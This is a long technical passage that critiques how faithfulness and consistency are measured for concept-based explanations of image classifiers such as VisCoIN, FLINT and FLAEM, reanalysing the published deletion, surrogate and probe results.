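Parekh and colleagues found the same pattern in the audio system from *Listen to Interpret*, where the median fall was 0.002, 0.004, 0.012, 0.040 and 0.113 as they lowered τ from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.2. Nearly two thirds of the final fall comes from the last step, which also removes components with a relevance between 0.1 and 0.3. By this measure, a faithful set of concepts may be much larger than the handful anyone would inspect.

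### Removing a fixed number

One remedy is to rank the concepts by relevance and remove the same number from each system. VisCoIN's random baseline already works this way, but the comparison with FLINT and FLAEM does not.

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) evaluate PCMNet, a classifier that finds object parts and learns concepts within each part. They remove the top one to five concepts from the classifier's decision, without redrawing the image, and call the resulting falls F(1) to F(5). They rank concepts by activation alone or by activation times weight, the product VisCoIN uses for relevance.

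Fixing the number doesn't settle the ranking of systems either. On Stanford Cars, with concepts ranked by activation times weight, PCMNet has an F(1) of 59.33, against 10.83 for the strongest version of PIPNet, a network that explains its predictions through small image patches. At F(5), PIPNet leads by 95.66 to 91.73. The same reversal occurs on birds. (The unit is unclear. The definition refers to a fall in confidence and the results to a fall in accuracy, but PIPNet's 95.66 is larger than its accuracy of 88.5%, so the figures can't be percentage points of accuracy.)

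The order in which concepts are removed can matter more than how many are removed. For the ResNet50 version of PIPNet on cars, F(5) is 93.15 when concepts are ranked by activation times weight, but only 1.21 when they are ranked by activation alone. A strongly active concept may have little or no weight for the predicted class, in which case removing it has little or no effect.

Removing a fixed number of top-ranked concepts also favours systems with few concepts. When Alehdaghi and colleagues reduced the number of part prototypes in PCMNet from nine to four, F(1) on cars rose from 55.10 to 79.96, while F(5) hardly changed (91.52 and 91.01). They explain that the smaller model concentrates its decision on fewer, more influential concepts. With a fixed number, a reader therefore always has the same number of concepts to examine, but the share of the evidence they account for varies.

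VisCoIN's results show that this share can differ greatly between data sets. Parekh and colleagues kept only the most active concepts of each photograph, discarded the rest before the linear layer and measured g's accuracy. On faces, accuracy was 79.92% with four concepts and 87.71% with all of them, although guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. On birds, it was 23.75% with four concepts, 70.07% with 32 and 79.44% with all 256. Removing the top five concepts would therefore be a drastic intervention on faces but probably a mild one on birds.

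### Curves over every cut

Experimenters can avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting the classifier's output as they remove concepts, or add them back, in order of importance. The deletion and insertion tests of *FACE* do this. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) calls the two versions C-Deletion and C-Insertion.

The curve still depends on how the concepts are ranked. *CRAFT* reports deletion and insertion curves from five runs of 100,000 images each, ranking concepts by either TCAV, which measures the prediction's sensitivity to a concept, or Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. The Sobol ranking gave better curves, a result that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats. Two systems with equally good concepts could therefore get different areas under the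 curve because one measures importance less well.

*A Holistic Approach* solves this problem for a linear layer. It proves that several importance measures are optimal for both curves when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. One of them multiplies each input by its gradient. In a linear layer the gradient is the weight, so this measure is activation times weight, which ranks concepts in the same order as relevance in VisCoIN. However, the proof covers concepts removed inside the network, so it doesn't guarantee optimality once the generator has redrawn the image and g has computed new activations from it.

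VisCoIN's curve, which Parekh and colleagues call preliminary, is computed through the image. It comes from the experiment on birds that restores the concepts in steps, where the area under the curve is 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT. Besides covering a different range of cuts, the curve tracks accuracy, whereas the faithfulness score uses the probability of the predicted class. It also adds concepts in order of activation instead of relevance, so a highly active concept that counts against the class would enter near the start.

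The tenfold gap between the areas seems to come mostly from reconstruction quality. If the area is an average over the curve, VisCoIN averages about 70% of the 58% accuracy it reaches with all concepts restored, and FLINT about 93% of its 4.5%. FLINT needs fewer concepts to approach the accuracy its decoder allows, as its sparser activations would suggest. So the curve removes the dependence on τ but not on the decoder. It also gives weight to cuts with a hundred or more concepts, far too many to serve as an explanation.

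### What to report with the score

A relevance threshold sets how important a concept must be, relative to the strongest one, to be removed. This is reasonable for examining one system, but comparing systems requires more information. Alongside each median, a report should give the average number of concepts removed per image and the dictionary size. The share of positive contributions removed would also help, since it shows whether the test removed most of the evidence or only a little. The report should also state how the test ranks concepts and whether it keeps those with negative relevance.

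The most useful addition would be a plot, for every system, of FF_x against the number of concepts removed in order of relevance. Readers could then compare the systems at three concepts or at thirty, and see whether their ranking changes in between. For the faces, it would show whether VisCoIN, FLINT and FLAEM really change rank or whether the thresholds just remove different numbers of concepts from each.

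## What a fall in probability does and does not prove

Suppose an experimenter has settled on a relevance threshold and finds a median FF_x well above zero, as Parekh and colleagues do for VisCoIN on all three photo data sets. It is tempting to conclude that the removed concepts matter to the classifier. Strictly, though, the test establishes only that g gave one generated image a lower probability than another. The conclusion needs some further premises:

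1. The reconstruction is a fair substitute for the photograph.
2. The score reflects what the concepts encode, and not just how the decoder learned to draw.
3. The redrawn image is one that the classifier can judge sensibly.
4. Setting the activations to zero removes all of the concepts' information, and the classifier in the test is the one that needs explaining.

Each premise can fail. Some failures make a concept look worse than it is and others make it look better, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

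### The reconstruction as a substitute for the photograph

On the bird data, g correctly classifies 79.44% of the photographs but only 58% of VisCoIN's reconstructions. So for at least 21% of the test photographs, g classifies the photograph correctly but its reconstruction incorrectly. In those cases, the species predicted from the photograph is no longer the most probable one, even before the test removes any concepts.

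FF_x cannot exceed g(x̃)_ĉ, so a poor decoder limits the score whatever the concepts are. For example, a dictionary might encode every species perfectly but have a decoder that draws only blurs. If g then gives the predicted class a probability of 0.03 on the reconstruction, the score cannot exceed 0.03. With a much weaker dictionary and a good decoder, the probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.60, for a score of 0.20. The limit holds for every image, so the median score cannot exceed the median of g(x̃)_ĉ either.

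FLINT's near-zero score on birds is probably an example of this, because its g recognises only 4.5% of the reconstructions. The median of g(x̃)_ĉ would give the cap directly, but Parekh and colleagues do not report it.

FF_x starts from the reconstruction rather than the photograph, so faults that both generated images share, such as a smeared background, cancel out in the comparison. This is the best defence of the design, but it doesn't help if the decoder failed to draw the red eye, because the subtraction can't measure the loss of a feature that the reconstruction never contained.

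One remedy is to report the fall as a share of the starting probability:

relative fall = FF_x / g(x̃)_ĉ = 1 − g(x_rem)_ĉ / g(x̃)_ĉ

Measured as relative falls, the drops from 0.95 to 0.80 and from 0.16 to 0.01, which FF_x scores alike, score 0.16 and 0.94. But the ratio is erratic when the starting probability is tiny. A classifier that gives 200 species equal probability assigns each 0.005. If removal lowers one species' probability to 0.002, the relative fall is 0.6, even though g did not identify the species in either image. A rise from 0.002 to 0.02 would score −9.

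A safer version would use only images whose reconstruction g still assigns to the original class, and would state how many there are. On birds this might keep somewhat more than half of VisCoIN's 1,000 test images but only about fifty of FLINT's. Those fifty would not be a typical sample, because they would be birds that even a poor decoder can reconstruct recognisably. The relative fall therefore makes the comparison between systems fairer, but not completely fair. If a decoder loses the relevant features altogether, no rescaling can show whether the concepts contained them.

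### The classifier's part in training the decoder

A classifier can recognise VisCoIN's reconstructions partly because the γ term in VisCoIN's loss rewards this. The table lists the faithfulness scores that Parekh and colleagues measured on birds at a threshold of 0.2, alongside three measures of image quality, for which lower is better.

| γ | LPIPS | Pixel error | FID | Median FF_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
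| 0 | 0.52 | 0.142 | 13.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.161 | 15.85 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.192 | 8.84 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.209 | 11.54 | 0.24 |

As γ rises, reconstructions look less like their originals, as measured by both pixel error and LPIPS. FID shows no such trend and is best at γ = 0.2. FID compares whole collections of images, so a system can score well by generating realistic birds that differ from those in the photographs.

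A critic could therefore say that the faithfulness score measures a training choice. Without the term, VisCoIN does no better on birds than FLINT. FLINT and FLAEM train their decoders only to match pixels, so VisCoIN's lead over them depends on a term that their training lacks. Finding out how much the generator and the concepts contribute would require training FLINT's decoder with the same term. The scores on the three photo data sets also fall in the order of their γ values (0.171 for faces with γ at 0.2, 0.146 for birds at 0.1 and 0.118 for cars at 0.05). This may be a coincidence, since the data sets differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to use the scores to rank how well VisCoIN explains faces, birds and cars.

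A good reply to the critic is that the γ term applies to x̃, never to x_rem, and contains nothing about relevance or removal. The system could satisfy it by sending the class information through the supporting representation Φ′, which the test does not change, and FF_x would then stay close to zero even at a high γ. Since the score rose, at least some of the additional class information must pass through the concept activations. The choice of concepts also matters, because removing random concepts at γ = 0.1 lowers the median probability by only 0.007. The near-zero score at γ = 0 may be due to the cap again, if g gives those reconstructions a low class probability. On this reading, the training term makes the test possible but does not guarantee that a system will pass it.

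The reply does not rule out the spurious features that Parekh and colleagues suspect at high γ. Since f stays frozen during training, the translator has many chances to find patterns that f happens to respond to, and g, which works from f's hidden layers, probably responds to them too. Removing the concept would then remove such a pattern and lower the probability, so the score would be correct for generated images but misleading for photographs, which never contained that pattern.

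An independent classifier could test for this. If a network of a different design, trained separately on photographs, also assigns the species a lower probability when the relevant concepts are removed, the concepts probably control ordinary visual features. If the probability falls only for f and g, spurious patterns are the more likely explanation. The γ term trains both the concept network and the translator, so the γ comparison mixes two effects. To separate them, one could freeze the concepts from the run with γ = 0, retrain only the translator with the term switched on, and measure how much of the score returns.

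### Whether the classifier can judge the redrawn image

Deletion tests have a more general problem, which researchers first discussed for heat maps. If someone paints a grey rectangle over a bird's head, the probability the network assigns to the bird's species will fall. The cause could be the missing head or the rectangle itself, since the training images contained nothing like it. Such an image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it lies outside the range of images the network learned from, and the network's output for it may have little to do with how the network classifies real photographs.

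Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), extend the objection to concepts. They survey the deletion tests used with earlier methods and find that almost every one follows a different procedure. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with invented content, CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero in one of its two tests, and CRAFT sets the concept to zero inside the network. They object first that nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. Setting a concept to zero should remove it entirely and leave all others untouched, but nothing ensures that it does either. They also object that the altered input or embedding (the list of numbers the network uses to represent the image) may be unrealistic. They cite earlier work in which an attacker changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and so hid its reliance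 on undesirable features from explanation methods that use such inputs.

That paper supports its case with argument and the heat-map literature. The experiments appear in a related paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025). They took a ResNet50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, found 12 concepts for the class "face", and deleted them one after another from a picture of a face. For concepts found by clustering, they kept the order of deletion the same and replaced the affected embeddings with zeros, the average embedding of the class, or the average of the remaining embeddings. The probability of "face" fell soonest with zeros, which would suggest that the concepts were faithful. It stayed high for longer with either average, which would suggest the opposite. Because the test used a single image, it shows that the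 choice of replacement can change the result, but not how often it does.

They also ran an out-of-distribution detector on the embeddings of a whole test set while deleting ten concepts. The share of images flagged rose considerably for concepts found by clustering or by non-negative matrix factorisation, though for factorisation only after the seventh deletion. For concepts found by principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each embedding by its differences from an average, the detector flagged nothing, because deleting PCA concepts moves an embedding towards that average, which is well within the normal range. But the average embedding of faces still contains much information about faces, so Kumar and colleagues doubt that this procedure deletes the concepts at all. Keeping embeddings realistic can therefore conflict with removing concepts completely.

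VisCoIN favours realism in this trade-off. Its sparsity term keeps most concepts inactive in most images, so zero is an ordinary value for any one concept. Its translator builds in the generator's average latent vector, and training keeps latent vectors near that average, so zeroing concepts will tend to move an image towards a typical bird rather than something unrealistic. In addition, g has learned from both generated images and photographs. The random baseline helps too, because its images go through the same generator and g's output barely changes.

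FLINT and FLAEM produce much less realistic reconstructions than VisCoIN. The FID of the reconstructed birds is 15.85 for VisCoIN, 53.16 for FLINT and 51.15 for FLAEM, and on faces the figures are 8.55, 30.45 and 39.73. FLINT scores better than VisCoIN on faces, with a fall in probability of 0.201 against 0.171, but part of FLINT's fall could be caused by odd-looking faces. The published random baseline can't show whether this happened, because it uses VisCoIN's concepts and generator.

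The objection partly applies even to VisCoIN. Each concept is often zero, but an image with all 27 or so of its relevant concepts set to zero and everything else intact may resemble nothing in the training data. Realism also worsens a second problem. To keep the image realistic, the generator must replace the red eye with another eye, perhaps a black one, which is evidence for other species. The probability of the bronzed cowbird may then fall because the image has lost evidence for the cowbird or because it has gained evidence for the grackle, and FF_x adds the two effects together. They are especially hard to separate when there are only two classes, as on the face data, because any probability that "young" loses goes to "old".

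The experimenter could also easily run a detector like that of Kumar and colleagues on the redrawn images and report which species gain the lost probability. If many species gain it, the image has probably become less informative, but if most of it goes to one species, the generator has probably drawn a different bird.

### What the removal leaves behind

The amount of class information Φ′ can retain depends on what its five latent vectors control. Parekh and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing StyleGAN's 14 vectors into four for coarse features, four for medium ones and six for fine ones. Φ′ sets three of the four coarse vectors and the two finest, and a species with a distinctive outline might well be recognisable from the coarse ones. Φ′ has as many numbers as the concept maps, 2,304 on the bird data, and no sparsity term constrains it.

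They trained a version without Φ′, and its reconstructions of birds were somewhat worse (an LPIPS of 0.584 instead of 0.545). They report no faithfulness score for it, so the amount of class information in Φ′ is unknown. One could easily measure it by setting every concept to zero, keeping Φ′, reconstructing the test images and counting how many g still classifies correctly.

Information can survive in the concepts as well. Suppose two concepts both encode the red eye, with relevances of 0.3 and 0.15. At a threshold of 0.2, the test removes only the first, and the second may be enough to reconstruct the eye. The orthogonality term in the loss discourages such duplicates but doesn't rule them out. Leftover information of either sort keeps g(x_rem)_ĉ higher and so lowers the score. A clearly positive FF_x is therefore less vulnerable to this objection than to the others, but a low one remains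 ambiguous.

Removal can also take away too much. Suppose someone has given the name "squint" to the face concept that changes both a squint and a beard. If the probability of the class falls when the test removes this concept, the beard may have caused the whole fall. The test supports a claim about the function φ_k, but not about the name someone has given it.

### The classifier in the test

All these probabilities come from g, which is the right network to test if it is the one in use. Relying on g is a problem if someone uses VisCoIN's concepts to explain f, the pretrained classifier.

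The networks g and f have similar accuracies on birds, 79.44% and 80.56%, but they don't necessarily make the same predictions. If they made their mistakes on different birds, they would disagree on 40% of the test set. They surely disagree on far fewer birds, since g learned to imitate f, but we can't tell that from the accuracies alone.

The experiment in which g was trained on true labels gives a better reason for caution. Both runs used features from the same frozen f, and g was almost equally accurate in each, yet the median FF_x was 0.076 in one and 0.146 in the other. At least one of these numbers must be a poor guide to f. The direct test would be to compute f(x̃)_ĉ − f(x_rem)_ĉ, where ĉ is f's own prediction, and the system already has everything this requires. However, the γ term trains the reconstructions on f's output, so the score from f would be more susceptible to spurious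 features than the score from g.

### Reproducing the output without deleting anything

Kumar and Ahuja conclude from the problems of deletion that researchers should stop using it to measure faithfulness. They instead define an explanation as faithful if one can work out the model's output from it. Testing this requires a surrogate, which is a rule that turns the explanation into a prediction, and a measure of the distance between that prediction and the model's output.

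Their method, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, uses the simplest rule available. Let p_{i,k}(h) be the strength of concept k in the network's final embedding h, as computed for class i, and α_{i,k} the importance that the explanation gives to it. The predicted score for class i is

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} · p_{i,k}(h)

SURF then compares the scores ŷ with the model's true scores y, and the resulting probabilities p̂ with the true probabilities p, across all C classes:

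score error = average over images of (1/C) Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|

probability error = average over images of ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

A probability error of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability is assigned to the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja insist on a simple surrogate because it represents the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that step needs a neural network, the explanation leaves it unexplained. They also want the surrogate to use the importances, which two earlier measures of this type do not. The ICE measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and feeds it to the rest of the model. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the embedding.

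They tested the three measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the model's last layer. A second kept its concepts but drew the importances at random, and a third randomised both. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 to 0.883 across the three, and its score error from 0 to 2.70 to 3.17, so both ranked them correctly. ICE's measure did not distinguish the first two. One version of ConceptSHAP's measure rated the completely random explanation far above the perfect one, with a probability error of 0.125 for the random explanation and 0.865 for the perfect one. The check shows that SURF beats its closest relatives, but it included no deletion test, so it doesn't show that FF_x or CRAFT's test would fail.

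They then applied SURF to seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a ResNet50 that classifies 101 kinds of object. Agreement is the share of images for which the surrogate's top class matches the model's.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
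| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few active features, misplaces about a fifth of the probability. On a second task, estimating age from a face, its surrogate's estimates differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average.

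The table also shows how much the result depends on the definition. ICE's concepts lead to the right top class in 98.9% of cases, but their probability error is still 0.628. Part of such an error can come from the importances rather than the concepts. In an earlier version of this measurement, Kumar and colleagues kept the concepts from PCA and fitted only new importances, and the probability error fell from 0.879 to 0.216. SURF is a fair measure of the whole explanation the user receives, but treating it as a measure of the concepts alone would misjudge them.

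Avoiding deletion does not remove the dependence on familiar images either. Kumar and colleagues slightly altered 100 training images to make the explanation and the model diverge. For PCA concepts with fitted importances and positions, the probability error rose from 0.038 to 0.627. An explanation that reproduces a model's output well on ordinary images can therefore do so badly on very similar ones.

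SURF applies only to a model's last layer, and VisCoIN computes its concepts from three depths of f, so the method would need to be adapted, though its underlying idea still applies. VisCoIN's g is already a linear rule from concepts to class scores, and as an explanation of itself it has zero error. Kumar and Ahuja make the same point about networks with a built-in explanation, which they think need no faithfulness check. As an explanation of f, g's error is the distance between g(x) and f(x), which one can compute on photographs without generating any images. This distance would measure how closely g matches f, but not whether the generator's pictures of the concepts show what g relies on, which is what FF_x is meant to test.

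### Transplanting concepts from another image

One can also avoid zeros by replacing an image's concepts with those of another image. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, use this approach, which they call concept cloning, on a deepfake detector, a network that sorts pictures of faces into real and manipulated ones. They learned 16 concepts from one of its later layers. Each internal representation X then splits into a base B, at which every concept detector is undecided, and a set of concept coefficients u:

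X = B + Sᵀu

The matrix S holds one direction for each concept. For a source image s and a target image t, the test combines the base of one with the coefficients of the other and passes the result to the remaining layers:

X_syn = B_s + Sᵀu_t

If the detector relies on the concepts, it should now assign the target's label, and it did so in 87.34% of cases. In a second test, Vanian and colleagues added or removed chosen concepts in images that the detector had misclassified. This corrected 99.8% of the misclassifications.

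The first figure, 87%, is less impressive than it sounds. The detector has only two verdicts, and about 78% of the test images are fake. If the pairs were random and the detector's verdicts followed those proportions, source and target would agree in about 66% of cases (0.784² + 0.216²) without any transplant. Vanian and colleagues don't report this baseline. Under the same assumptions, at least 63% of the pairs that began with different verdicts must have switched, which is good evidence of influence but well below 87%. The 99.8% figure is even weaker evidence, because the experimenters knew which answer they wanted and pushed towards it. With two classes, a hard enough push in almost any relevant direction might succeed. A control with random directions would show how often an arbitrary push works.

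The design has an advantage over zeroing, however. The transplanted coefficients come from an actual image, so they do occur together, even if their combination with another image's base does not. The idea would suit VisCoIN. One could combine the concept activations of a cardinal with the Φ′ of a cowbird, generate an image, and classify the result with g. With 200 classes, guessing would succeed about once in 200 attempts, so a high rate of "cardinal" would be strong evidence for the concepts. Frequent predictions of "cowbird" would show that Φ′ carried much of the class information.

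### Small additions instead of removal

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, compare removal with a much gentler intervention. Their experiments mainly concern language models, but their definitions cover image classifiers too. They describe a concept by an activation function on the network's hidden representation h. In the simplest case this is vᵀh, where v is the concept's direction. Ablation makes the smallest change to h that brings the activation to zero, and ε-addition takes a tiny step that raises it as much as possible:

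ablation: h → h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) · v

ε-addition: h → h + εv

The out-of-distribution objection applies only weakly to the tiny step, which barely changes the original representation. Ablation, however, can be a large step, and it also changes the activations of other concepts. The activation of a second concept with direction u changes by −(vᵀh / vᵀv) · uᵀv, which is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal or the first concept was inactive. This formula expresses Kumar and Ahuja's objection algebraically.

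Removing a concept and strengthening it slightly measure different things, and they can rank concepts differently. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the predicted class a lead of 6 points, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.998. If one concept supplies 5 of those points, removing it lowers the probability to 0.73, but strengthening it by 1% raises the probability by only about 0.0001, because it is already close to 1. In a second image, the lead is 0.5, all of it from one concept. Removing that concept lowers the probability less, from 0.62 to 0.50, but strengthening it by 1% adds about 0.0012, ten times as much as in the first image. Small additions therefore have the most effect on uncertain predictions and can give a low score to the concept that made the classifier certain. Li and colleagues also offer versions that record the class score before softmax, which avoids this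 problem.

They also check whether each measure gives similar results when someone repeats it or applies it to a different part of the data. They discarded the version of ε-addition based on the change in training loss because it was too unreliable. The same check on FF_x would need only a second random sample of 1,000 images. Parekh and colleagues report one median for each setting, so the small differences among their scores are hard to interpret.

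### Accuracy from the concepts alone

A last family of measures asks how well one can predict the class from nothing but the concepts. PACE, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, fits a logistic regression from the concepts to the model's predicted label and counts the errors. ConceptSHAP's measure compares two accuracies after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − guessing) / (accuracy of the model − guessing)

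These measures are easy to compute, but they show that the concepts are sufficient for the prediction, not that the model uses them. In FLAEM, Sarkar and colleagues argue that concepts which explain a prediction should contain enough information to reproduce it, so they train a second classifier on the concepts and penalise it when its predictions differ from the main network's. But the main network computes its own prediction separately, so one could delete the concept branch after training without changing any of the main network's answers, however accurate the branch was.

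VisCoIN and FLINT avoid that problem because g predicts only from its concepts. On the bird data, applying the completeness formula to g and f gives similar scores, 0.99 for VisCoIN and 0.96 for FLINT. Their faithfulness scores at a threshold of 0.2 are much further apart, at 0.146 and 0.002 respectively. Both dictionaries contain nearly all the information needed to identify the species, and the large difference appears only when that information has to pass through an image.

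## Consistency: whether a probe recognises the change a concept makes

The faithfulness score measures the relevant concepts as a set, so it can't show whether a given concept makes the same change in every image. Someone who named a concept "red eye" after looking at a few redrawn cowbirds could be wrong about the other images. Parekh and colleagues therefore compute the second score, consistency, for each concept separately.

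For any image, the hidden layers of the classifier f produce a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. The hypothesis is that if a concept makes the same kind of change in every image, turning it up should move all these points in roughly the same direction. A single flat boundary should then separate the points for images drawn with the concept high from those for images drawn with it at zero. If the concept reddens the eye in some images and darkens it in others, the points move in conflicting directions and no flat boundary will separate the two sets well. To test this, researchers train a probe to find the boundary and measure its accuracy on new images.

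### Drawing the two sets of images

For a given concept k, the experimenters find the classes for which it is most relevant and take the 100 images from those classes that activate it most. The highest activation among these images is φ_k^max. The decoder then draws each image twice:

x_k⁺ is the drawing with φ_k(x) set to λ · φ_k^max

x_k⁻ is the drawing with φ_k(x) set to 0

Here λ is the separation strength, set to 2 in the main results; a larger value makes the two sets easier to separate. All other activations stay the same. The experimenters do this separately for training and test photographs, with a new φ_k^max for each, producing 200 images for training the probe and 200 for testing it.

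Parekh and colleagues give every positive image the same activation, whereas for the pictures used to name a concept they multiply each image's own activation. If the highest activation among the 100 images is 5 and λ is 2, they set the concept's activation to 10 in every positive image. This doubles the activation in the strongest image but multiplies it by five in an image where it was 2. Each activation is a 3 × 3 map, and the single value may fill all nine cells, in which case the positive images would no longer show where in the photograph the concept was active. The researchers call the high activation "constant" but don't say whether it is the same across the map.

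The probe compares an exaggerated version of the concept with its absence. Neither set includes the ordinary reconstruction x̃, which has the concept at its natural level, so the difference the probe detects may come from the exaggeration, the removal or both.

All 100 photographs activate the concept strongly, so the score provides little information about images in which the concept is usually inactive. The bird dataset, CUB-200, has at most about 30 test photographs per species, so the 100 must include at least four species, and a bird concept has to make a recognisable change in all of those species to score well. The face data has only two classes, so all 100 photographs could come from one class.

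### The probe

Every drawn image goes through the classifier f. The probe uses the output of the second of ResNet50's four blocks of layers. This output is 512 feature maps of 32 × 32 values each. Pooling reduces each map to one number, so an image becomes a list h of 512 numbers.

Features at this depth usually respond to colours, textures and small shapes rather than to whole objects, and pooling discards most information about position. The probe may therefore detect that an image contains more red, but it will not reliably distinguish a red eye from a red patch on the wing. The second block is also the shallowest of the three depths from which VisCoIN computes its concepts.

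The probe is a linear support vector machine. It gives each of the 512 numbers a weight, adds a constant and answers "high" if the total is positive:

s(h) = v · h + b

Training chooses v and b so that the boundary, where s(h) = 0, separates the two sets with as wide a margin as possible. The setting C determines how heavily training penalises images on the wrong side of the margin. A low C means strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small even if the probe misclassifies some training images. Parekh and colleagues try values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 and choose among them by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the 200 training images into five parts, train on four, check the accuracy on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for checking.

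The probe needs regularisation because it has more features than training images. In a space of 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 200 points into any two groups, except in unusual cases such as two identical points with different labels. A probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on the training images even with random labels, so only its accuracy on the test images counts.

### The score

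Let q_k(x) be 1 if the probe labels an image "high" and 0 if it labels it "zero". The consistency of concept k is the share of correct labels among the 200 test images:

CC_k = (1/200) Σ [ q_k(x_k⁺) + 1 − q_k(x_k⁻) ]

The sum runs over the 100 pairs. If the probe recognises 92 of the high drawings and 78 of the zero drawings, it labels 170 of the 200 drawings correctly, so CC_k is 0.85. It would get the same score by recognising 85 of each.

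Guessing gives a score of about 50%. A concept with no effect on the drawing gives exactly 50%, because its two drawings are identical and the probe gives both the same label, which is right for one of them. This can happen if the concept has zero activation in all 100 photographs, since doubling zero changes nothing, or if the decoder's output doesn't depend on the concept. A score near 50% may therefore mean either that the concept makes a different change in each image or that it makes no change the probe can detect.

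### Results at a separation strength of 2

Parekh and colleagues compute CC_k for every concept in a dictionary and report the mean and standard deviation across concepts, which the table gives as percentages. All three systems have the same number of concepts on each photo data set, and each generates the images with its own decoder.

| Data set | Concepts K | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
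| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 64 | 85.5 ± 13.9 | 82.6 ± 22.7 | 57 ± 17.3 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 256 | 85 ± 8.4 | 72.6 ± 18 | 55.6 ± 13.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 256 | 82.7 ± 8.3 | 70 ± 16.3 | 54.9 ± 13.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 25 | 94.3 ± 7.4 | 96.2 ± 4.8 | not reported |

VisCoIN has the highest mean on all three photo data sets, but its lead over FLINT on faces could easily be due to chance. A rough way to judge the leads is to treat the concepts as independent samples, so that the standard error of each mean is the spread divided by the square root of the number of concepts. On birds, VisCoIN leads by 12.4 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference (1.2 points), and the result for cars is similar. On faces, it leads by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 3.3.

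The same applies to FLINT's lead on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, which is 1.9 points with a standard error of 1.8. These calculations also assume that a second training run would give similar concepts, which nobody has tested. The safest reading is that the two systems are about equally consistent on faces and clothing, and that VisCoIN is clearly more consistent on birds and cars.

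The faithfulness scores followed a similar pattern, and the decoders may again explain much of it. But a weak decoder harms the two scores to different degrees. FLINT's faithfulness on birds was close to zero, yet its consistency was 72.6%, well above chance. The probe needs only some difference between the high and zero drawings that recurs across photographs, and even an image too blurred to show a recognisable cowbird can contain such a difference.

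VisCoIN's consistency score on faces rises from 85.5 ± 13.9 to 93.8 ± 6.8 when ProgressiveGAN replaces StyleGAN2-ADA as the generator. Parekh and colleagues attribute this, like the higher faithfulness, to the stronger changes that ProgressiveGAN makes. Even the concept that controls both a smile and long hair can score well on consistency if the two always appear together.

With ResNet101 as the classifier f, the score on birds rises from 85 ± 8.4 to 94 ± 6.2. Parekh and colleagues again attribute the rise to better hidden features. However, the probe also takes its features from f, so replacing f changes the probe as well as the concepts. The concepts may have become more consistent, or ResNet101's features may make the same changes easier to detect. Testing both sets of drawings with a probe on one fixed network would distinguish these explanations.

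### What the mean and spread conceal

A mean and a standard deviation don't show how many concepts fail. FLINT's scores on faces, 82.6 ± 22.7, can't be clustered symmetrically around the mean, because one standard deviation above it would be 105%. A dictionary in which two thirds of the concepts scored 100% and one third scored 50% would have a mean of 83.3% and a standard deviation of 23.6, close to the published figures. If FLINT's scores look like this, most of its face concepts are perfectly consistent and a large minority are useless.

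VisCoIN's smaller spread on birds does rule out a large group of failures. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the share of scores at least a distance d below the mean can't exceed

(spread)² / ((spread)² + d²)

The spread for VisCoIN's bird concepts is 8.4, and a score of 50% is 35 points below the mean, so at most 5% of the concepts (13 of 256) can score 50% or less. The same calculation allows up to 39% for FLINT. These are upper limits rather than estimates, but they show that VisCoIN's smaller spread counts in its favour as much as its higher mean.

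The mean also weights every concept equally, whether it contributes to the predictions for dozens of species or hardly affects any. If the 13 possible failures included the most relevant concepts, many explanations would rely on them, but if all 13 were rarely used, they would do little harm. A plot of each concept's CC_k against its highest class-average relevance would show which is the case.

### Sampling error

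Each CC_k comes from only 200 test images, so it would vary somewhat with a different choice of photographs. If the probe is right with probability p on each image, and the images are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / 200 )

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points when p is 50% and 2.5 points when p is 85%. The 95% interval for a concept that scores 85% therefore runs from about 80% to 90%, and concepts that score 83% and 87% may well be equally consistent.

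When a concept scores near 50%, sampling error makes it hard to tell whether it has any recognisable effect. A probe that guessed independently on each image would score above 56% about one time in twenty. In a dictionary of 256 concepts whose changes had nothing in common across images, about 13 would therefore exceed 56% by chance. FLAEM's mean on birds is 55.6%, so many of its concepts are probably indistinguishable from guessing, although the mean over all 256 is too far above 50% to be due to chance.

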